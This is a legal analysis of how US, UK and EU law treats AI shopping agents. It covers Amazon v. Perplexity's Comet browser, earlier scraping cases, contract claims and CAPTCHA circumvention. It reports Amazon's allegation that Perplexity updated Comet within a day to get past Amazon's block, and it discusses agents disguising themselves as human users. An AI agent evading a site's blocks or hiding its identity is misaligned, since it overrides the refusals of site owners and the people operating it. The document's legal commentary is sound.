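All these defendants had clearly accessed someone else's computer, so the courts could go directly to whether they had permission. With BrandTotal's software, it was unclear whether it had accessed Meta's computers at all. Meta sued BrandTotal over UpVoice 2021, a browser extension that recorded data Facebook sent to users as they browsed normally and passed it on to the company.

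In 2022 a federal trial court in California declined to impose CFAA liability for copying data through a browser extension. According to Smith, the court reasoned that the extension copied only data Meta had already sent to individual users and did not "proactively" communicate with Meta's servers. The court also relied on the rule of lenity. On this view, the defendant needs no permission from the platform because the copying happens on the user's computer. The Ad Observatory's extension, which recorded the political ads its volunteers saw, would have a similar defence.

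The reasoning comes from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. It is also hard to apply to a shopping agent. When a person opens Facebook with UpVoice installed, Meta's servers receive the same requests they would have received without it, but an agent looking for toner sends its own requests, for pages the shopper may never have thought of opening.

### Ryanair and the $5,000 threshold

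Ryanair's dispute with Booking.com is the closest of these cases to a shopping agent, since the software bought something from a seller's website for a customer. The airline sued Booking.com and related companies in Delaware in 2020, alleging that they scraped its website and resold its flights after it had told them to stop. Booking.com used a vendor, Etraveli, to make the bookings. The judge allowed Ryanair to argue that a company is liable if it directs, encourages or induces someone else's unauthorized access, so using a vendor was not an automatic defence. The CFAA covered Ryanair's website even though the airline is Irish and Booking.com is Dutch, because Ryanair had sold about five million flights to US customers in 2023.

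In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recounts that the judge distinguished between two parts of Ryanair's website before trial. Anyone could open the flight pages, so accessing them was not unauthorized, regardless of Ryanair's letters. The payment page required a myRyanair account, and entering it after the letters could be unlawful. But the page contained only what the customer had typed in, such as card numbers, so nobody had "obtained information" from it. That defeated the most common kind of CFAA claim and left Ryanair with claims based on fraud and damage.

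In July 2024 a jury found for Ryanair and put its losses at exactly $5,000. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, thought it impossible that the real loss would match the statutory minimum to the cent, and blamed a confusing jury instruction. In January 2025 the judge threw the verdict out after going through the costs that Ryanair attributed to Booking.com over one year:

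| Cost | Ryanair's figure | Provable loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities online | $9,912 | $0 | Customers paid the fee |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence of how much work came from false customer details |
| Running Shield, its bot-blocking software | $5,361.67 | $2,457.72 at most | No cost records for half the year |
| Fees to its reservation system | $49,234 | $0 | Same fee for every flight, however booked |

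Ryanair might still have lost with complete records. Booking.com calculated that even if the jury could extend the known Shield costs over the full year, they would total $4,886.22, and the judge thought that figure was, if anything, too high.

The loss threshold isn't always hard to meet. In Power Ventures, Facebook easily met it with the hours its employees spent investigating and responding. In Ryanair's case, the Delaware court told the jury it could also count the cost of preventing an impending unauthorized entry. A platform that keeps good records of its engineers' time has a better chance of meeting the threshold than Ryanair, which relied heavily on the costs of running an airline.

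Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit. In August 2025, before the court ruled, the two sides announced a deal allowing Booking.com and its sister sites to resell Ryanair's tickets. Ryanair confirmed that the deal ended all open litigation between them, according to Reuters' *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute*. Travel Extra reported that the trial court's ruling remains in effect. The ruling is therefore one judge's view, which no appeals court has endorsed or rejected.

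### The toner order under these cases

Under both the hiQ and Ryanair rulings, the CFAA offers the shop very little while the shopper's agent compares cartridges on pages that anyone can open, even if the shop has written to the developer. The shop's position improves when the agent logs in, because the account pages hold order history and saved addresses, and an agent that reads them obtains information beyond what the shopper typed in that day.

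It is odd for authorization to depend on a login when anyone can open an account for free. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists, noted that under the Ryanair ruling, a company can use a letter to bar access to information that anyone could get by signing up. The judge answered that the login was a real barrier because Ryanair's system let some people create accounts and blocked others. Many shops could make the same argument, since most close accounts they suspect of fraud.

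Once an agent is past the login, whether its access is unauthorized depends largely on whether and how the shop has objected. Under the Ninth Circuit's cases, a ban on agents in the terms of service is not enough. A letter to the developer was enough in *Power Ventures* (2016), although one commentator doubts that the case is still good law in that circuit (*Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog). These courts did not rule on measures between the two, such as a page that appears only to agents and tells them to leave. Such a page gives clearer notice than an IP block, but it may reach only the software and nobody at the company that built it.

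The agent's design also matters. Power contacted Facebook from its own connection, as a cloud agent would. The 2016 judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. The same court pointed out that assumption in August 2026, when it held that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. A local agent, which works from the shopper's computer, falls somewhere between Power and UpVoice.

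### Britain and the European Union

Anti-hacking law in Britain and the EU also gives weight to the platform's permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. A shop controls its own servers, so its refusal carries great weight, though a customer might claim a right to let others see the customer's own account. The Act may leave a local agent's developer more exposed than US law does, because making the shopper's computer fetch a page could count as causing a computer to perform a function. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" when the offender infringes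 a security measure, at least in serious cases. Permission can come from the owner or from another right holder in the system or part of it, which gives customers a slightly stronger argument that their own permission counts. It is unclear whether an agent infringes a security measure by using a password that the customer willingly supplied. Under the directive's preamble, breaking terms of service should not, on its own, lead to criminal liability, much as the Ninth Circuit held in Nosal's first appeal.

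## What did Amazon v. Perplexity decide about AI agents?

None of the older cases involved software that decides for itself what to click. When the Ninth Circuit considered such software in 2026, it found almost no case law to guide it and ruled on only one element of the CFAA claim. It held that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, because the people using Perplexity's browser were the ones accessing them. The court did not decide whether Amazon's refusal should outweigh its customers' permission.

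### Warnings, a barrier and an update

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity predates the Comet browser. In November 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, and its lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had then agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies settled terms.

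Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, at first only to subscribers paying $200 a month. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarizes Amazon's complaint, which says that on August 4 Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to identify themselves in its store and that Perplexity could not deploy Comet's agent there. According to the complaint, Shevelenko answered that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity was advertising it as agentic.

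Comet was hard to detect because its user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to tell websites what software it is, was the same as Google Chrome's. Amazon's engineers had to study network traffic and browser data to find a fingerprint that distinguished the agent from ordinary customers. On August 19 they blocked it from customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. Amazon says Perplexity released the update to evade the block. On appeal, the companies still disagreed about whether Perplexity had knowingly altered the user-agent string after the block.

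Amazon complained twice in September to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. Perplexity made Comet free for everyone on October 2. On October 31 Kaba sent a formal letter demanding that Comet stop evading Amazon's barriers and identify itself, with a deadline of 5 p.m. the following Monday. The letter also demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents, so Amazon could have blocked Comet the day after it complied.

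The letter cited *Power Ventures*, the 2016 case in which Facebook's cease-and-desist letter had ended an outside company's permission to access Facebook's computers. By then Amazon had taken nearly all the steps Facebook took in that case. Amazon sued on November 4 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It asked for an order keeping Perplexity's agents out, destruction of the data they had collected, and damages. It put its losses at well over $260,000. Perplexity replied the same day with a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation".

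### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She thought it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Following *Power Ventures*, she reasoned that customers' permission was not enough to authorize access after Amazon had expressly refused it.

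According to PPC Land (2026), the order required Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy any customer data they had obtained there. It defined an AI agent as any software deployed through Comet that could act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on other companies' websites for a user. Read literally, this definition might have covered a feature that fills in a delivery address. Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to compensate Perplexity if the injunction later proved wrong, but the judge required no bond.

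The judge paused the order for seven days, and Perplexity appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit then suspended the order during the appeal. As a result, the ban never came into force.

Lawyers who follow scraping cases had criticised the order because it contained so little about the technology. Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled calling it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The court wrote that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts "through its Comet browser", and Perplexity based its appeal on disputing those words.

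### Who enters Amazon's computers?

Three judges heard the appeal in June and lifted the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), and neither of the other two judges wrote a separate opinion.

Smith began with the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that Comet's assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so it cannot be the one who accesses anything.

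This part of the opinion decides less than it seems to, because ruling out the assistant leaves open whether Perplexity or the customer uses it to gain access. The definition of "whoever" that Smith cited includes corporations, so Perplexity counts as a person under it just as the customer does.

Smith used the definition of "access" from *Van Buren*, which is the act of entering a system or part of it. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity used the assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's servers.

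The parties largely agreed on the facts here. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the customer's computer and send back instructions, but only the browser exchanges anything with Amazon. Smith concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's computers, and that it is the customer who enters, with the assistant's help.

Amazon responded that the assistant's autonomous actions belong to Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers determine what the assistant does next. Smith acknowledged that the assistant depends on both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions, but did not fully explain why the user's direction should be decisive.

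The ruling makes most sense if it matters both that the request came from the customer's computer and that the customer wanted it made. The lack of direct contact between the two companies' servers can't fully explain it. If a criminal takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank's computers, the criminal is the intruder, not the laptop's owner, even though the criminal's own machine may never contact the bank. Comet is different because the computer's owner asked for the visit.

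Lawyers have emphasised different facts in the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, emphasises that the user's browser sent the requests and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. EFF, whose description of Comet the court adopted, emphasises that users operate the tool. The two readings lead to the same result for Comet but may lead to different results for other agents.

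### Lenity and the risk to users

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant when a criminal statute is unclear. Smith wrote that even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, liability here would require a novel interpretation far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking. The ruling therefore depends somewhat less on the analysis of "access", because a judge who found that analysis weak could still agree that the statute doesn't clearly cover Comet.

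The court also worried that Amazon's customers could face criminal liability. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who switched on the assistant was helping it, and a prosecutor could charge the customer with conspiracy or aiding and abetting. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way.

Under Amazon's theory, users might have been accomplices. The court's answer creates a different risk for them because it treats them as the only people who access Amazon's computers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asked in the comments whether Amazon could bring anti-hacking claims against Perplexity's users instead.

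A CFAA claim against an ordinary customer seems unlikely to succeed. The customer is allowed to enter their own account, and in the Ninth Circuit breaking a website's terms is not enough for CFAA liability. The risk would grow if Amazon told a particular customer to stop using the account, because individual notice was decisive in *Power Ventures*. This is an inference, since the court did not discuss claims against users. Retailers also have commercial reasons not to accuse their customers of hacking.

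### The California claim

Amazon's second claim rested on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which is broader than the CFAA in some respects. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone else to access it. The Act also defines access to include causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions. A company whose servers send an assistant the instruction to click a button could well be causing input to an online shop's computers.

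Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader but held that the claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. It still depended on which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and Smith concluded that was the user. Smith spent one paragraph on this and did not explain why the user and Perplexity could not both have caused the access. This is probably the opinion's weakest point. California's courts have final authority on what the state's law means, and they could disagree.

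### Amazon's evidence of harm

A preliminary injunction also requires likely irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later could not repair. The trial judge had found such harm likely because Perplexity evidently intended to continue. The appeals court decided that continuing was probably lawful under these statutes, so Amazon needed other evidence of harm, and Smith thought the evidence it had was weak.

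Amazon relied partly on statements that the assistant "may not" choose the best price, delivery method or product. Kaba's letter gave one concrete example, which was that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way. Smith compared this with an older case in which customs officers detained goods that a company had promised to new customers with large orders. Those customers plainly would not get what they had ordered. A worse shopping experience is a vaguer harm, and it was unclear whom customers would blame for it, since they had chosen to use the assistant.

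The security evidence was better but still limited. Amazon cited several researchers who had found weaknesses in Comet. Perplexity replied that it had addressed the weaknesses and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. This doesn't prove that Comet was safe to use in a signed-in account. A platform that could document real attacks on its customers through an agent would have a much stronger case for an injunction, provided it also had a valid legal claim.

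The court did not address the separate question of whether Amazon had lost the $5,000 that a CFAA claim requires. The trial judge had found the evidence of that loss "essentially undisputed", because Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

### What the court left open

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on access, so it did not decide whether the shop's refusal overrides the customer's permission. *Power Ventures* therefore still binds any company in that circuit that does access a platform's computers. McCarthy welcomed the new ruling as better than the one it replaced, but noted that it was not the outright rejection of *Power Ventures* some people had hoped for.

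Smith listed other limits on the ruling. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort (civil liability for wrongful harm). The ruling also did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms of service, and it applied only to the technology described in the parties' filings. Smith expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers.

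The ruling is also preliminary. The judges predicted that Amazon was unlikely to win on this record, but they did not finally decide whether Perplexity broke the law. Orin Kerr made the same qualification in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), written after the June hearing, and called the case an important one to follow. Trial courts in the nine western states of the Ninth Circuit must follow the ruling's reading of the statute. Federal courts elsewhere may find it persuasive or ignore it.

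### Four ways to order toner

The ruling is fairly clear about agents built like Comet, but lawyers have to work from its reasoning for other designs. Suppose the retailer has told the developer in writing to keep its agents out.

| How the agent works | Whose computer contacts the shop | Who probably accesses it | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent, carrying out a task the shopper has just set | The shopper's | The shopper | The Ninth Circuit decided this, at a preliminary stage |
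| Cloud agent with the shopper's stored password | The developer's | The developer | Inference, with *Power Ventures* in support |
| Cloud agent on a schedule, with no shopper present | The developer's | The developer | Inference, slightly stronger |
| Local agent whose developer can override the shopper | The shopper's | The shopper, unless the developer uses that power to enter | Inference on a point the court left open |

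With a local agent, the letter has little effect under the CFAA because it withdraws the developer's permission to enter, and the developer isn't the one entering. The shopper may still be breaking the shop's terms.

The developer of a cloud agent can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most, because the developer's own machine logs in to the shop. That is close to what Power did with Facebook. The 2016 judges only assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, so a developer could still argue that its machine is just a tool the shopper operates remotely. Goldman's comments on the case mention a copyright precedent that would help, *Cablevision*, in which the court held that customers who pressed record on a video recorder run on the company's equipment made the copies themselves. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that reasoning to hacking law, especially when the customer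 asks for toner and the developer's model presses all the buttons.

Storing the password matters mainly because a developer that holds it can enter the account at any time, even when the shopper hasn't assigned a task. Kaba pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords. According to Insurance Journal, Perplexity said that passwords stayed on users' devices. The terms don't show that Perplexity collected any passwords, but a developer that wants to rely on the August ruling would be wise not to claim the right to do so.

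Suppose the shopper tells a cloud agent to check the shop every Monday and reorder toner whenever it costs less than $60. The developer's machine may visit while the shopper is asleep, which makes it harder to describe the visit as the shopper's own, though people still regard automatic bill payments as theirs. A local agent on the same schedule would better test what the court meant, because the shopper's computer would make the visit without anyone sitting at it. The shopper probably still accesses the shop in that case, because the opinion does not require the user to be present, but Comet's users, unlike this shopper, had typically just asked for something.

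The developer's power to override its agent is the hardest point to judge. Every company that can update its software, including the makers of ordinary browsers, has some power over what that software does on users' computers. If that power alone counted as access, the ruling would protect almost nobody. A better test seems to be how the developer uses it. A developer that stops the agent from buying a dangerous product has overridden the shopper without accessing the shop's site itself. But if the developer uses idle shoppers' computers to collect the shop's prices for its own database, the visits serve the developer, and the shoppers have not asked for them. It would then be fair to say that the developer is accessing the site, even though every request came from a shopper's home.

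### Should the route decide?

A shopper can buy the same cartridge through a local agent or a cloud agent. Either way, the shop loses the same advertising revenue and handles the same return if the cartridge doesn't fit, so it is strange that only the cloud agent's developer should face a federal anti-hacking claim. The JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, points out that the ruling determined who accesses the site by where the agent communicates from, while AI companies are increasingly moving their agents onto their own servers. The ruling may therefore protect a shrinking share of agents.

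It could also encourage worse designs. A cloud browser keeps the agent away from the user's other files and accounts, which can limit the damage if a malicious page manipulates it. Developers who now choose a local design for legal reasons would give up that separation. They might also build hybrids in which the cloud agent does all the work but sends its requests through a small program on the user's computer.

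Goldman recalled an older example of such a hybrid, from a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers grab seats quickly. As Goldman understood the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through a range of internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. After the August ruling, it is unclear whether such a company is supplying a tool or using one. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how each developer helps its users and to treat the developer as the one acting once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". That would bring inconsistent results and expensive lawsuits.

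The best argument for using the route is that people need to know in advance what a criminal law like the CFAA forbids. A developer can check whether its servers contact a shop more easily than it can tell whether a court will think its model had too much influence over the choice of toner. EFF, which advises programmers on legal risk, reports that the CFAA comes up often even for people who only make tools that let others use websites in new ways. A small developer of such tools gains a good deal from a rule it can apply before it gets sued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, more cautiously describes the decision as potentially offering AI developers "a measure of protection".

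The route is also an imperfect sign of how much control people have over an agent. They can close a browser on their own computer and can usually watch what it does, whereas a cloud agent can carry on after they have switched the computer off. So the route is a defensible way to decide who might be a hacker, but a poor way to decide which agents a shop should have to accept, because it has almost nothing to do with the shop's reasons for refusing them. Goldman saw no easy answer to that larger question. Websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but they will also use that power against visitors who are merely unwelcome.

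### Rehearing refused, complaint amended

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August opinion, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost reported that the court refused on September 10, leaving the opinion in place.

Amazon then challenged the factual basis of the opinion. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted a claim it made to the judges. Perplexity had argued since at least March that only Comet's users, not the company, accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

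The allegation could matter a lot, depending on what Amazon can prove. Evidence that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly would remove the main fact the court relied on and make Comet look much more like a cloud agent. Evidence that Perplexity controlled the assistant more tightly than it had admitted would raise the question the judges left open. A misstatement about something else, such as how long Perplexity keeps screenshots, might damage the company's credibility without changing who accesses the shop.

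Amazon has also begun to address users directly. When it blocked Meta's Muse assistant that same weekend, it used a popup to tell people who had sent Muse to shop that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted as customers. Amazon said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta said the assistant could use what people shared without seeing their passwords. Constantin observed that both the popup and the amended complaint rely on contract law, which the August ruling had left available to Amazon.

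## Can contracts, other legal claims or technical blocks keep agents out?

Amazon still has several legal options after the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, including contract law. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists contract, copyright, circumvention of technical measures and tort as claims that may still work against unwanted access. Most of these are awkward to use against an agent, because the customer agreed to the shop's terms but a different company made the agent.

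### What the customer agrees to

A contract needs assent, which is clearest online when a user clicks a button or ticks a box next to a statement that they accept the terms. US courts usually enforce terms accepted this way, even if nobody read them. Some sites only post a link to their terms and declare that anyone who uses the site agrees. Courts enforce those terms only if the visitor knew about them or could hardly have missed them. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms linked at the foot of every page, although the link was close to the checkout buttons.

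A shopper with an account has normally clicked to accept the shop's terms, so the toner shop starts in a good position to enforce them. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) contain a section on agents, defined as software or services that take "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must name itself in the user-agent string of every request. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, complete a CAPTCHA or get around a block, and it must truthfully answer any question on a page about whether it is a computer. Even an agent that follows these rules must stay away if Amazon has asked it to. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows in its record *Amazon Conditions of Use* that the version dated August 14, 2026 kept the identification rule.

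Amazon's definition of an agent is so broad that it might cover a password manager that fills in a login form without being asked. Amazon presumably doesn't want to ban everyone who uses one.

Other clauses in the same contract matter just as much. Amazon gives customers a "non-transferable, non-sublicensable" licence to use its services, which it can cite against customers who think they can lend their permission to someone else. Customers also accept responsibility for all activity under their account or password. If an agent orders the wrong cartridge, Amazon can cite that clause regardless of who built the agent.

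eBay has taken a similar line. According to *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*, it changed its user agreement to prohibit "buy-for-me agents" that it has not sanctioned, while leaving room for formal partnerships.

A customer who sends an agent into a shop with terms like these has probably broken a contract, but it's less clear what the shop could win by suing. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and the loss from one shopper who skipped the sponsored listings might be a few cents. A claim against a customer may also never reach a public courtroom. ConductAtlas reports that Amazon has replaced court proceedings with individual arbitration, though another summary on the same page says disputes go to courts in King County, Washington. The contract is therefore mostly useful against customers as a reason to close their accounts.

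### Can the terms bind the developer?

To enforce its terms against an agent's developer, a retailer has to show that the developer itself agreed to them. Amazon's agent terms cover anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of" an agent, and "enable" describes a developer fairly well, but broad wording doesn't make a company a party to a contract. A shopper who accepts the terms also has no authority to agree to them on behalf of Meta or Perplexity.

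LinkedIn succeeded with a contract claim against hiQ, even though hiQ had won the well-known anti-hacking ruling over its scraping of public profiles. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement while using the site for its own business, including advertising. In November 2022 Edward Chen, a federal trial judge in California, ruled that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping profiles and by hiring contractors who logged in with fake accounts. hiQ argued in its defence that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and tolerated it, and Chen left that question for trial. The companies settled the next month. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and agreed to destroy the data it had collected and the software it had built on that data.

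A developer that has never opened an account may still be bound by a site's terms if it keeps using the site after learning them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, considered Verio's use of a robot to query a database of domain-name owners every day. The terms arrived with each answer, so Verio had received them before every query except the first. The judges compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price sign only after biting into it, but who can't claim after a few days to be surprised that the apples aren't free.

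A Texas court applied the same idea to a company that bought things for customers. Kiwi.com, an online travel agency, sold Southwest Airlines flights without Southwest's agreement and continued after Southwest sent letters citing its terms. In 2021 the judge granted a preliminary injunction on the contract claim. This is probably the most useful US precedent for the toner shop, because Kiwi was placing orders that customers wanted, not copying data for resale or pretending to be a customer's friend.

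Kiwi itself used Southwest's website, though, and the developer of a cloud agent likewise uses the shop's site itself. The developer of a local agent would certainly argue, as Kiwi couldn't, that only the shopper "uses" the shop in the sense that creates a contract, since the Ninth Circuit held in Comet's case that only the shopper enters the shop's computers. But the August ruling interpreted a criminal statute, and a court deciding a contract case wouldn't have to follow it.

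### Two rulings for Bright Data

Platforms did worse in two 2024 cases against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells data from websites. Meta sued it for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts on both, so it had clearly agreed to their terms at one point. But in January 2024 Judge Chen ruled against Meta because the terms covered only people's use of Facebook and Instagram as account holders, not logged-out scraping of public pages. Meta lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month.

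The ruling depended on how Meta had written its terms, and other platforms can write theirs differently. Amazon, for example, applies its conditions to anyone who visits its site. That wording avoids Chen's point but raises the problem of assent again, since a logged-out visitor usually hasn't clicked to accept anything.

In May 2024 another judge in the same court, William Alsup, dismissed a complaint by X, the social network, against Bright Data. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, but X wanted to use its contract to stop others from copying those posts, or to charge them for it. Alsup held that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, such a claim because X was in effect creating a private copyright system for material it did not own. He later let X try again with more detailed allegations about strain on its servers, but not with the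 claims about copying.

Courts disagree about how far copyright preemption goes. It should matter less for an agent that buys toner than for a scraper, since a ban on placing orders by software restricts how customers buy, which has little to do with copyright. Amazon's separate ban on the "collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices" looks more likely to be preempted, because copyright law deliberately leaves facts such as prices free for anyone to copy.

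### Encouraging customers to break the contract

If the developer isn't bound, the shop can accuse it of getting the customer to break a contract that does bind the customer. In California, a company suing for inducing breach of contract has to show that:

1. it had a valid contract with a third party,
2. the defendant knew about the contract,
3. the defendant intended to bring about a breach, or knew that one was substantially certain to follow,
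4. the third party did break the contract,
5. and the breach caused the company damage.

This claim fits agents better than any other here. It doesn't matter who accesses the shop's computers, and the shop can make sure the developer knows about the terms by sending it a letter. The shop can use its own records to prove which customers accepted them. Damage is harder to prove, for the same reason as in a claim against the customer, although a shop could add up the losses from every customer who used the agent. California courts may also require an independently wrongful act if either side could have ended the contract at will, as customers and shops usually can.

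Computer games provide a good precedent. In the 2000s a company called MDY sold Glider, a program that played *World of Warcraft* on the owner's computer while the owner did something else. The game's publisher, Blizzard, banned bots in its terms and ran software called Warden to detect them. By 2008 MDY had sold about 120,000 licences. Glider closely resembled a local agent, except that it was not an AI model. It operated an interface made for people, in a customer's account, at the customer's request and against the platform's wishes.

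In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider had broken their contract with Blizzard but had not infringed its copyright. Blizzard's claim that MDY had interfered with those contracts survived preemption, but the judges sent it back for trial because Arizona law required Blizzard to show that MDY's conduct was improper, and the evidence on that was disputed. In the toner example, a court today would face much the same question of whether it is improper to sell people a tool for shopping in a way the shop dislikes. Glider harmed other players, who had to compete against machines. When software chooses one customer's toner cartridge, the only others who might be worse off are the sellers who paid for sponsored listings.

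### Trespass on a server

Trespass to chattels is an old legal claim for interference with someone's movable property, such as a horse or a cart. The owner must show that the defendant intentionally interfered with the property without permission and that the interference caused damage. In a case about a website, the property is the server.

eBay used it successfully in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, which let people search more than 100 auction sites at once. Bidder's Edge sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. By eBay's figures, that came to as much as 1.53 per cent of the requests eBay received and 1.10 per cent of the data it sent out. eBay didn't show that its site had slowed down. The judge granted an injunction partly because other companies would do the same if Bidder's Edge could, and together they might overload the system.

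Three years later, California's Supreme Court made such trespass claims much harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. Intel complained that its employees lost time reading and discussing them. The court held, by four votes to three, that this was not trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The majority read the eBay decision as a case about a threat to the servers themselves, and did not reject it.

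If an agent that buys toner opens 30 pages per order, it would take more than 3,000 orders a day to match the traffic from Bidder's Edge, and many of those shoppers would otherwise have opened the pages by hand. Most of a shop's real objections, such as lost advertising and mistaken orders, concern harm to the business rather than to its computers, as did Intel's complaint about distracted staff. A small shop that a popular agent visits thousands of times an hour would have a stronger case.

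### Getting past a digital lock

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. A platform can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss, which makes the law attractive to companies that struggle to show damage.

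Blizzard won on this claim because the Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the game's live world and that MDY was liable for selling a program that got past it. In the 2007 Ticketmaster case over ticket-buying software, a federal trial court in Los Angeles had already found that a CAPTCHA probably counted as such an access control. A developer could therefore be liable if its agent completes the shop's CAPTCHA, but probably not for having the agent log in with the shopper's password. A federal trial court in New York held in 2004 that someone who used a borrowed password without permission had not circumvented anything, because a password system is meant to grant access when it receives a valid password.

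The platform also has to show that the measure protects a copyrighted work. A game's world easily qualifies. Product photographs and descriptions may qualify too, but the manufacturer often owns the copyright. Prices and delivery dates don't qualify.

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, including SerpApi, which sells the results of Google searches to developers. Reddit alleged that they took its users' posts from Google's results pages by circumventing SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots out of its search engine. It said it had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could see, and that the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Google also sued SerpApi that December, arguing that Google's search results include copyrighted material licensed from others. SerpApi said it provides information that anyone can see in a browser without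 signing in.

Reddit has a harder case to make than Google because it did not build the barrier, SearchGuard, and its users own the posts behind it. Google, which built SearchGuard, still has to persuade a court that the system controls access to creative works and doesn't simply protect Google's business from bots. A retailer that brought the same claim against a shopping agent would face a stronger version of that objection, since its whole complaint would be about who may shop.

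### Contracts in Europe

European law gives website owners considerable freedom to restrict software by contract. Ryanair sued PR Aviation, a Dutch company that compared budget flights using data from Ryanair's website. Visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction of data for commercial purposes. PR Aviation relied on the EU's Database Directive, which gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights that no contract can remove.

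In January 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that those guarantees apply only to databases that the directive protects. If Ryanair's flight data had no such protection, the directive did not limit what Ryanair could put in its terms. Oddly, this means a company can restrict the use of its data more tightly by contract when the data have no special legal protection than when they do. This is nearly the opposite of Alsup's ruling in the X case, where the lack of a copyright weakened the contract.

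The court left national law free to set limits, and other EU rules can still invalidate unfair terms in consumer contracts. Competition law can also apply, as it did when German banks tried to stop customers from sharing their login codes with payment services.

### Signs, tests and closed accounts

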